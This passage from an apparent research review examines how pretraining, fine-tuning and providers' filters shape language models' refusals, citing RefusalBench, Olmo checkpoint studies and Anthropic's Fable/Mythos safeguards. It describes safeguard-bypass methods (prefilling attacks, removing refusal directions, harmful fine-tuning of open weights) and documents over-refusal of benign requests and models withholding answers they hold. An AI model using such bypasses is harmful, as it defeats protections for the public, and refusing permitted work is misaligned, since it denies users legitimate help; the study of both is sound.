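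Kissane and colleagues also tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They added each chat model's refusal direction to the activations of its base model, and the base models then refused over 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing it from the LLaMA base model did not have this effect.

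Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base to post-trained models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while a version with only SFT refused 99% and Meta's fully post-trained version 98%. The base model's refusal direction had little in common with those of the other two.

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
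|---|---|---|
| None (fully post-trained model unchanged) | 98% | 0% |
| Fully post-trained model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had a stronger effect on the SFT model. Adding it made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. The SFT model therefore responded to the base direction but didn't need it to refuse harmful requests. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in all three models.

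These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues. A base model can have a refusal mechanism that a chat model's refusal direction activates, and post-training can then give the chat model another mechanism that no longer depends on the original. How much of the original survives probably varies between models. Neither study shows that a base model's refusal rate predicts the refusal threshold of the chat model built from it.

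### Safety data in pretraining

Some researchers deliberately add safety material to pretraining data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain its dangers and turned the most harmful examples into requests followed by refusals. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining for one model, after 20% of pretraining for another and after 60% for a third. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

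Before any fine-tuning, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. Models that started on the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest with ordinary sampling, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on math problems, the model with the 20% start was the safest. These findings do not conflict with Lu and colleagues' experiment, in which order mattered, because all three models given safety material continued to see it until pretraining ended. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so these findings do not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

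In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a different method, called Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divided pretraining documents into short passages and inserted a label after each one, marking it safe or unsafe. After unsafe passages they also added a marker, which trained the model to stop writing. They then used the same kind of labels in SFT.

To find out what the model had learned before SFT, the researchers gave base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The share of harmful completions fell from 9.89% with standard pretraining to 2.92% with the labels. This measure differs slightly from a refusal rate because the model may stop after starting to write something harmful, without declining the request.

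The benefit for the finished chat model depended on matching supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li and colleagues tested this with a prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Safety labels in training | Unsafe replies under prefilling attack |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 7.5% |

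Labels in pretraining alone made no useful difference, but when SFT also used them, they more than halved the remaining unsafe replies. The standard model and the model with labels at both stages almost never gave unsafe answers to direct harmful requests. As in Lu and colleagues' experiment, pretraining's effect appeared when something put pressure on the refusals that fine-tuning had taught.

The extra protection was still fragile. It depended partly on the provider mixing some of the original SFT data into any later fine-tuning and adding a marker at the start of each reply to trigger a safety judgment. Without these measures, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe replies from 7% to 79.5%. Users who download an open-weight model can skip both measures.

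Models pretrained on safety data can also refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. It declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, calling the style culturally inappropriate. SafeLM's post-training also differed from that of the comparison models, so its pretraining data may not have caused the refusal.

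### Removing knowledge and teaching refusal

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model is less able to help with a harmful task. This doesn't necessarily change its refusal threshold, because the model may still attempt the task and fail.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from both the midtraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks used to train its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

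Those scores measure success, which depends on both willingness and ability:

**score = (1 − p) × s**

Here p is the share of tasks the model declines and s is its success rate on the tasks it attempts. If the unrestricted version attempted everything, its s was 90.5%. The new score could then come from s falling to 81.0% with no refusals, or from p rising to 10.5% with s unchanged. Moonshot attributes the drop to the removal of data, which makes the first explanation more likely, but the score alone is consistent with both.

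Tests of its predecessor, Kimi K3, show that limited ability does not imply a low refusal threshold. British and American government institutes found that it scored 32.2% on a test of exploit development, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable US models completed 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Yet Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and attacks without objecting. The institutes had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards so that blocked requests would not lower their scores.

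Removing data does not always remove the ability, either. Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world in which the harmful requests were questions about which drug would cause a given injury. They removed every statement that answered such a question directly but kept statements about each drug's side effects. After SFT, the model refused the harmful requests, but a prefilling attack still extracted correct answers to 30.6% of them. The model had worked out the answers from the side effects. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes almost stopped this, but it also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

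Removing unsafe text from the pretraining data might even make a model less likely to refuse, if the model no longer recognises what is dangerous. The poor results of Sam and colleagues' safe-only model are consistent with this, although their study did not measure a refusal threshold.

Refusal counts can also mix "cannot" refusals with "should not" refusals, as the replies of the LLaMA and Pythia base models show. Ordinary chat models learn the two kinds at different stages and from different data, so Son and colleagues used the same procedure to teach their own models both kinds before comparing them.

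### How far the results support the pretraining view

Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with the fine-tuning view. SFT gave all six models their refusals, and afterward they refused at similar rates. The pretraining text only affected how well those refusals lasted. Microsoft AI (2026) similarly says that earlier training gives its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 knowledge and competence but does not specify how it should behave, and that reinforcement learning teaches it to follow safety signals. This is a developer's account of its training design, not a test of whether earlier data affected the result.

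The later training in Lu and colleagues' experiment also never rewarded refusal. Including refusals among the preferred answers in DPO might have prevented most of the erosion in both models, leaving little for the pretraining text to prevent.

But users interact with the finished model, not the SFT checkpoint. Two finished models that differed only in their pretraining refused about 57% and 64% of harmful requests. In that setting, pretraining decided part of the threshold, even though SFT created the refusals that could later be lost.

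Whether it does so in frontier models is much less certain. Lu and colleagues' models had one billion parameters and were trained on little text by current standards. They scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is no better than guessing. The effect had also almost disappeared at the 4-trillion-token checkpoint, the one closest to a modern model's training length.

More safety text might restore it. For Olmo 3, 1% of pretraining would be about 59 billion tokens, whereas Lu and colleagues' safety collection contained only 219 million distinct tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining stage could hold 59 billion tokens of safety text, but they would make up more than half of it.

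Li and colleagues' method improved resistance to attack at every model size they tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, among models that received safety labels only in SFT, the larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, so larger models may need less help from pretraining. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which belongs to a class with about 3 trillion parameters.

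## The view that a closed model's refusals come partly from the service around it

Most of the experiments in the last two sections ran models without a provider's service around them, so the refusals came from the weights. The service around a closed model can also block a request that the model itself would have answered, and the serving-stack view is based on this fact.

### What can refuse besides the weights

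The filters, hidden instructions and account rules in a serving stack can each lead to a refusal. Filters are separate programs that check requests, replies or both. The instructions usually reach the model as a system prompt, and the account rules determine which models a customer can use and which filters apply.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such service in enough detail to follow a request through it. Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1, the publicly available version, to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a company's web server.

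1. The user's account determines which safeguards apply. Anthropic offers vetted organizations the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos 5.1, but this user has an ordinary account.
2. If the user is on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, the model also receives a system prompt with safety instructions. In Anthropic's tests, these instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.
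3. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal activations. It screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
4. A separate language model examines the flagged conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the service blocks the request.
5. If the service blocks it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Opus 4.8 may answer or refuse.
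6. If the service lets the request through, Fable 5.1 may still refuse it.

The chance that the user receives a refusal is then

**P(refuse) = qf + (1 − q)m**

Here q is the probability that the service blocks the request, and m is the probability that the model refuses a request that gets through. The last term, f, is the probability that a blocked request ends in a refusal. It equals 1 if the service returns an error and is lower if another model sometimes answers.

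Suppose the service blocks 40% of requests (q) and the model refuses 5% of the rest (m). If blocked requests return an error, the user sees a refusal 43% of the time. If blocked requests instead go to a second model that refuses 10% of them, the rate is 7%, even though the first model's weights are the same.

Filters can also make a model seem less sensitive to personas than it is. If a persona raises m from 5% to 15% but doesn't affect the filter, the refusal rate in the version with errors rises from 43% to 49%. A researcher would measure a change of 6 percentage points, although the model's own refusal rate changed by 10. But a persona could also affect the filter, which may process the same conversation as the model, and it could change the activations that Anthropic's probe reads.

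The probe blurs the boundary between model and service. Like a refusal direction, it relies on how the weights represent a request. But it is a separate component, and a provider can adjust when it triggers without retraining the model.

### One set of weights with two refusal policies

The clearest evidence for the serving-stack view is a pair of products that Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive ones.

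Fable 5.2's filters block penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit generation and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Fable and Mythos share their training, so differences in pretraining or fine-tuning cannot explain why Fable blocks a request that Mythos accepts.

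The split also affects test scores. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the previous pair, lists scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. When Fable's safeguards intervened, an Opus model completed the task. The gap should therefore equal the share of tasks blocked multiplied by the difference between Mythos's and Opus's success rates on those tasks. Apart from random variation, the safeguards must have intervened on at least 5.1% of tasks, and on more if Opus solved any that Mythos also solved.

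The gap was much smaller on a test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also attributes this difference to the safeguards. But Anthropic had earlier given a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the same test, so the 0.7-point gap would not establish an effect by itself.

In cybersecurity, the substitution is almost complete. The filters triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cybersecurity capability tests of Fable 5.1, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. A researcher who tested Fable 5.1's willingness to write exploits would therefore mostly be measuring the older model.

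The service can also block harmless requests that the model alone would answer. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic still expected Fable 5.1's filters to keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity requests, because the model's greater hacking ability had led the company to set a lower threshold for blocking, with a wide safety margin.

Providers can also move that threshold after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, by about 85% in August 2026. The reduction applied to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, while work in areas such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Studies of Fable 5 done before and after the change could therefore find different thresholds even though the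 weights were the same. The Fable 5 refusal rates in the first section may likewise depend on when they were measured.

Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. This comparison is weaker evidence for the service's role because the underlying model changed too.

### Access by verified identity

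Users get the looser policy by proving who they are. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Each relaxes safeguards only in its own field, so a biologist with access to Mythos 5.1 through the life sciences program still faces the other restrictions. The cybersecurity program also covers some of Anthropic's less capable models. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a post by Liu, a blogger who enrolled in the OpenAI scheme.

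Verified identity is different from a user persona. Anyone can write "I am a security researcher" in a prompt, and the claim can affect only the parts of the system that read the prompt. Verification changes the permissions on the account, so it can lower q even if the user never mentions their job.

Models can respond to unverified claims too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Persona experiments change only the text, so they can measure the effect of such claims but not the effect of verification.

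### What RefusalBench measured

Anthropic has described how Fable's filters work, but outside researchers often have to infer what a service is doing from its replies. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to infer this for requests about protein design. They work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a biological AI company that may have a commercial interest in models that refuse less biological research.

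The benchmark has 141 requests in 47 matched triples. Each triple asks for the same kind of task with three different proteins:

- a "benign" human protein with no biosecurity flags;
- a "borderline" protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen;
- a "dual-use" protein that is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

One triple, for example, consists of requests for a new protein that binds tightly to a human growth factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

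In May 2026, the researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models, with the same short system prompt describing a helpful computational biology assistant. Three other language models judged most of the replies by majority vote. A reply counted as a "strict refusal" if it declined outright or deflected the request. The table shows the refusal rates for 12 of the models.

| Model | Weights | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
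|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
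| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A model's overall refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it separated the three groups. Weidener and colleagues measured separation by subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dual-use rate. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 79 percentage points, while Opus 4.7 scored 23 and Kimi K2.6 scored 4. This measure assumes that models should refuse dual-use requests. That is debatable, because a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of an antidote.

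A separate set contained 15 explicit requests for help with something harmful. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused every time. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused once in 75 attempts.

Counting only refusals also misses partial help. Nine of the 18 models the researchers class as frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave hedged, incomplete answers to at least 10% of those requests.

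The researchers found no clear difference between American and Asian developers, although they had too few models to rule one out. After adjustment for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. If other models refused a request 10% of the time, Anthropic's would refuse it about 70% of the time. The estimate rests on only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and allowing for this gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 77.6.

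### Whether a filter or the model refused

Weidener and colleagues attribute the Anthropic effect to the access path (everything between the user and the reply) rather than to the weights alone. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models, or 99.8%, carried the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this to suggest that the refusals followed a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

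That inference is weak, because training can also produce uniform refusals. OpenAI, for example, used rule-based rewards to train a model to apologize briefly and say it could not help. The code also doesn't show that the wording was uniform. It is one of 16 broad categories, so two very different replies could both receive it.

The researchers' coding method is a further problem. When a service returned a marker showing that a content filter had blocked a reply, they automatically recorded a refusal for "safety policy" without consulting the judges. Those replies all have the same code because of the researchers' own rule.

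The marker is much better evidence. It accompanied all of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 explicitly harmful requests, and the vast majority of their refusals in a follow-up experiment with different system prompts. If the marker is accurate, the service blocked those replies.

It is less clear which service did so, because the paper attributes the marker to Amazon's Bedrock platform in one place, the model marketplace OpenRouter in another and Anthropic's own API in a third. A marker also cannot show what the model would have done without the filter, so it is evidence about q in the earlier equation but leaves m unknown.

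Different Claude models also agree closely, which suggests a shared filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same majority result on all 141 requests. In 703 matched attempts, they differed only six times, three in each direction. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had almost the same refusal rates in every group. Similar safety training could explain some of this agreement, but a common filter would explain it more simply.

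Judging by the majority of attempts, Opus 4.7 then refused 23 more requests, 21 of them benign, and still refused every request it had refused before. This is what would happen if Anthropic had lowered a threshold on a single scale of risk, whether in a filter or in the model. The refusal rate may have fallen since. The *RefusalBench* leaderboard shows Opus 4.8 refusing 57% of benign requests, although two of the three judges had changed by then.

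### Testing four system prompts

If a filter makes most of the decisions, changing the system prompt may have little effect. Weidener and colleagues tested this with 36 of the requests and five models. One condition had no system prompt. In the others, the prompt told the model that it was a senior researcher who should use judgment about dual-use risks, that the user was a credentialed researcher, or that it should refuse when in doubt.

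| System prompt | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Pro | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Model is a senior researcher | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| User is a credentialed researcher | 100% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Refuse when in doubt | 100% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Range (percentage points) | 5.6 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 35.6 | 26.7 |

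The researchers interpret the small ranges in refusal rates for Anthropic's models as a sign of filtering outside the model. But these rates had little room to change, because the models refused every borderline and dual-use request under every prompt, and those requests made up two-thirds of the test. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign requests ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, but averaging in the two groups that stayed at 100% reduces this 20-point range to 6.7 points.

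The large ranges for the other models came mostly from the instruction to refuse. Under the other three conditions, Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 never refused, which made them more stable than either Claude model. Nova Pro is also closed, yet it had the largest range of the five, so the experiment does not show that closed models in general respond less to system prompts than open-weight models do.

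Sonnet 4.6's results on benign requests provide better evidence of a filter. It refused 41.7% of them whether it had no system prompt, the benchmark's standard prompt or an instruction to refuse if in doubt. That last instruction made Nova Pro refuse at least 60% of the same requests. There were 12 benign requests with five attempts each, so 41.7% is 25 refusals out of 60. A filter that always blocked the same five requests would give exactly this result. A model could also give it without a filter, since Gondil's results suggest that models are usually consistent about a given request.

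Sonnet 4.6 refused most often when the prompt said that the user was a credentialed researcher. If this effect is real, claiming a credential has the opposite effect to verifying one with Anthropic, which makes refusal less likely. But the result depends on only 12 requests, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without the claim overlap (49% to 73% and 30% to 54%), although the paper describes them as separate.

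The figures for other companies' models depend heavily on how the researchers counted refusals. They had to replace two of their three judges for this experiment, and one of the new judges labelled 58.1% of the replies it saw "non-responsive", including long technical answers, so they left that category out. With it included, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt would have been 93.3% instead of 15.0%. Anthropic's figures barely depended on this choice because most of its refusals never reached the judges.

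### Kimi K2.6 and open weights

Open-weight models don't always refuse less than closed ones, even though anyone can run them without a provider's filters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench and declined 91.5% of requests about ordinary human proteins. The closed Nova Pro had one of the lowest refusal rates, similar to those of the open-weight Llama and DeepSeek V3.2.

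Moonshot's models do not refuse readily on every subject, despite Kimi K2.6's rate. In the government tests described in the previous section, K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, helped with exploits and cyberattacks without objecting.

Kimi K2.6's refusals may not all come from its weights either. Weidener and colleagues reached every model through an API, and a company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters. Anyone with enough computing power can check this by downloading Kimi K2.6 and running the 141 published requests without a host, whereas only Anthropic can run the same test on Claude.

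## Refusal measured at each training stage

Running a downloaded model excludes the effects of the provider's service, but a finished model still combines the effects of every stage of its training. For a few model families, the developers also publish a checkpoint after each stage. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same requests to see when refusals appear and whether they persist through later training. Most of this work uses Olmo and Tulu, two families from the Allen Institute for AI.

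### Harmful requests across twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B on two public sets of harmful requests: 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate. Each version answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. The table shows the share of answers that did, which the researchers call the unsafe rate. The Instruct versions reply directly, the Think versions reason first, and the RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

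| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
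| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, math | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

SFT made by far the largest difference, as the fine-tuning view predicts. Instruct went through two rounds of SFT, because the developers started its SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint. The first round cut the SORRY-Bench rate from 39.0% to 8.9%, and the second cut it to 3.0%.

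DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both test sets. It undid a little over a quarter of SFT's effect on AILuminate in each branch, measured in log-odds. Reinforcement learning lowered the SORRY-Bench rates again. On AILuminate it lowered the Think rate, but the Instruct rate ended at 9.8%, about twice its level after SFT.

Some of these differences may be noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings, its SORRY-Bench rates were 3.0% and 3.9%. The final Instruct rate of 3.9% is therefore no evidence of a lasting change on that test. The rise on AILuminate is more convincing, since the two runs there differed by only 0.6 points. With SORRY-Bench's own judge model, the rates were much higher but also rose after DPO, from 14.2% to 24.9% of requests fulfilled for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think.

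A reply that wasn't a refusal still counted as safe if it dodged the question, answered a harmless version of it or was too confused to help anyone. The base model's unsafe rate of 39.0% therefore doesn't mean that it refused the other 61% of requests. The base model also received each request as plain text to continue, whereas the later versions received it in a chat format.

This makes the RL-Zero results hard to interpret. These versions skipped the stages that normally contain example refusals, yet the one rewarded for following instructions had an unsafe rate of only 10.3% on SORRY-Bench. The base model may have already learned a tendency to decline, which then surfaced without refusal training. That would fit the pretraining view, but the chat format or less useful answers could also have lowered the rate. Reinforcement learning alone does not reliably make a model safer, since the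 general version did worse than the base model on both tests.

Labunets similarly compared five checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, using 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. The base model refused very few, but the SFT, DPO and two reinforcement learning checkpoints refused nearly all. Because refusals were already close to 100% after SFT, this test could not have detected a modest change in the threshold afterward.

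Removing the refusal direction suppressed substantially fewer refusals at the SFT checkpoint than at the later ones, although the direction stayed almost the same. Refusals at the later checkpoints therefore seem to depend more on a direction that was already present after SFT.

### Refusals of sensitive survey questions

DPO had the opposite effect in a study of opinion questions. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether models would predict answers to 864 survey questions in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and another 47 as benign, such as how important family is.

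The table follows a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through training. For these figures, the prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country. Accuracy covers only the sensitive questions that the model answered:

**accuracy = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest option − lowest option)**

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y is the average answer in the survey.

| Olmo 3 32B checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
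|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals doubled after DPO and nearly doubled again after RLVR, while accuracy rose and then held steady. The base model's 20.5% refusal rate probably has a different cause, because the study counted any reply without a usable answer as a refusal, and some base models failed to answer benign questions about as often as sensitive ones.

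Three people checked 500 replies that the automated judge had counted as refusals and found that 27.2% contained an answer. Typically, the model said that it had no data or personal opinions and then gave a number. Correcting for these errors slightly increased the Olmo 32B model's measured excess refusal of sensitive questions after DPO and RLVR, so the errors do not explain the rise.

Zahraei and colleagues measure this excess as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones. For the finished Olmo models, it was 25.3 percentage points at 32 billion parameters and 9.8 at 7 billion. But size did not predict the excess across the 17 post-trained models of known size (rank correlation 0.169, p = 0.517). ALLaM 7B, an Arabic-focused model the same size as the smaller Olmo, had the largest excess at 37.6 points.

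The researchers conclude that the training recipe matters more than model size. The large gap between two 7-billion-parameter models supports this. However, 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size, and the study did not vary the recipe while holding the model constant.

### Answers behind the refusals

A model that refuses a survey question may still have a clear preference among the possible answers. For example, when asked to answer as an Egyptian, the finished Olmo 32B model refused to say whether terrorism can be justified. When the prompt asked about the average Egyptian instead, the model chose 1 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, close to the survey average of 1.1.

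To look for such preferences, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities a model assigned to its first token when it refused. That token might be "I", as in "I cannot answer", but the model also gives some probability to each numbered option. They kept only the options and calculated their average:

**ŷ = Σ k·pₖ / Σ pₖ**

Here k is an option's number and pₖ is the option's probability. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, 1% on "3" and 1% on "4". Then ŷ is 3.5. If the survey average is 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, the accuracy is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9.

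On sensitive questions, these hidden answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly, and were more accurate in 19 of 23 post-trained models. A fairer test calculates both kinds of answer from first-token probabilities and compares them on the same question. In that test the difference was 0.025 (p = 0.025), rising to 0.030 after the researchers removed likely labelling mistakes.

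On questions that models answered, the option with the highest first-token probability matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. This doesn't directly validate using the most probable option to infer an answer when a model refuses, since the options may then have very little total probability.

There are also reasons to doubt that the hidden answers are better. Reversing the order of the options changed a question's accuracy by 0.147 on average in one Tulu model, several times the hidden answers' apparent advantage in accuracy. When the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, that advantage disappeared, although the spread of the hidden answers still resembled the survey responses more closely. In most models, the hidden answers were also only weakly related to the country in the prompt.

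In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the refusal direction to the activations raised refusals from 15% to 100% on 20 test prompts. Subtracting it reduced refusals to zero, and the model then gave the answer it had assigned the highest probability. At one subtraction setting, though, 11 of the 20 replies were incoherent.

The other experiment tested Tulu 3 8B after DPO on pairs of prompts that asked the same question about different countries, where the model answered one prompt and refused the other. Copying activations from the answered prompt into the refused one turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while copying the other way turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The copied activations may also carry information about the other country, so the resulting answers were not necessarily ones the model already had for the refused prompts.

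Together, these results are good evidence that models can refuse questions they are able to answer, and weaker evidence that the withheld answers are more accurate than the ones they give. Many of these refusals are "should not" rather than "cannot" refusals, as defined earlier, even when the stated reason is a lack of opinions or data.

### A possible DPO feature in Tulu 3

Zahraei and colleagues also searched for the part of a model responsible for withholding these answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's activations into a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one layer of the final Tulu 8B model, they found a feature that was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions, under 0.4% of moderately sensitive ones and no benign ones.

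On sensitive questions, switching the feature off raised the answer predicted from that layer by an average of 0.292 scale points in the final model and 0.294 in the checkpoint after DPO. Each average covers 30 separately trained autoencoders, and the change was positive in 16 of them for the final model and 19 for the DPO checkpoint. Answers to benign questions did not change, because the feature was already inactive on them.

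The researchers suggest that DPO installed the feature. They found it in the DPO checkpoint, so the final reinforcement learning was not needed to create it. But they did not run the same test on the SFT checkpoint, so the feature could have existed before DPO. They also found no comparable effect in Olmo or Llama. Because they measured a predicted answer instead of a refusal rate, the feature has not been shown to play a role in refusals.

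### Adding safety training to a finished model

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found in *How I Aligned Your Model* that the same two methods, SFT and DPO, changed refusals in different ways. They made templates from harmful English prompts by removing the phrases that made them harmful. They then translated the templates and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless content, so each harmful request has harmless counterparts with nearly the same wording.

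They then gave finished chat models another round of SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless counterparts of the refused requests, and a large amount of general instruction data. Next, they ran DPO on pairs of answers sampled from the newly tuned model. The table shows the results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The first two columns are averages over 59 languages other than English, and the last uses OR-Bench.

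| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless twins refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% |
| With added SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| With added SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% |

On the template prompts, SFT made the model refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, as a lower refusal threshold would. DPO reduced both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, so it helped the model tell harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. On OR-Bench, by contrast, SFT halved refusals, and DPO brought most of them back.

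DPO's effect on OR-Bench also depended on the model.

| Model | Twins refused, before and after DPO | OR-Bench refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 28.4% → 19.8% | 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 13.4% → 6.3% | 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 13.5% → 6.0% | 45.6% → 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% → 5.3% | 35.7% → 24.8% |

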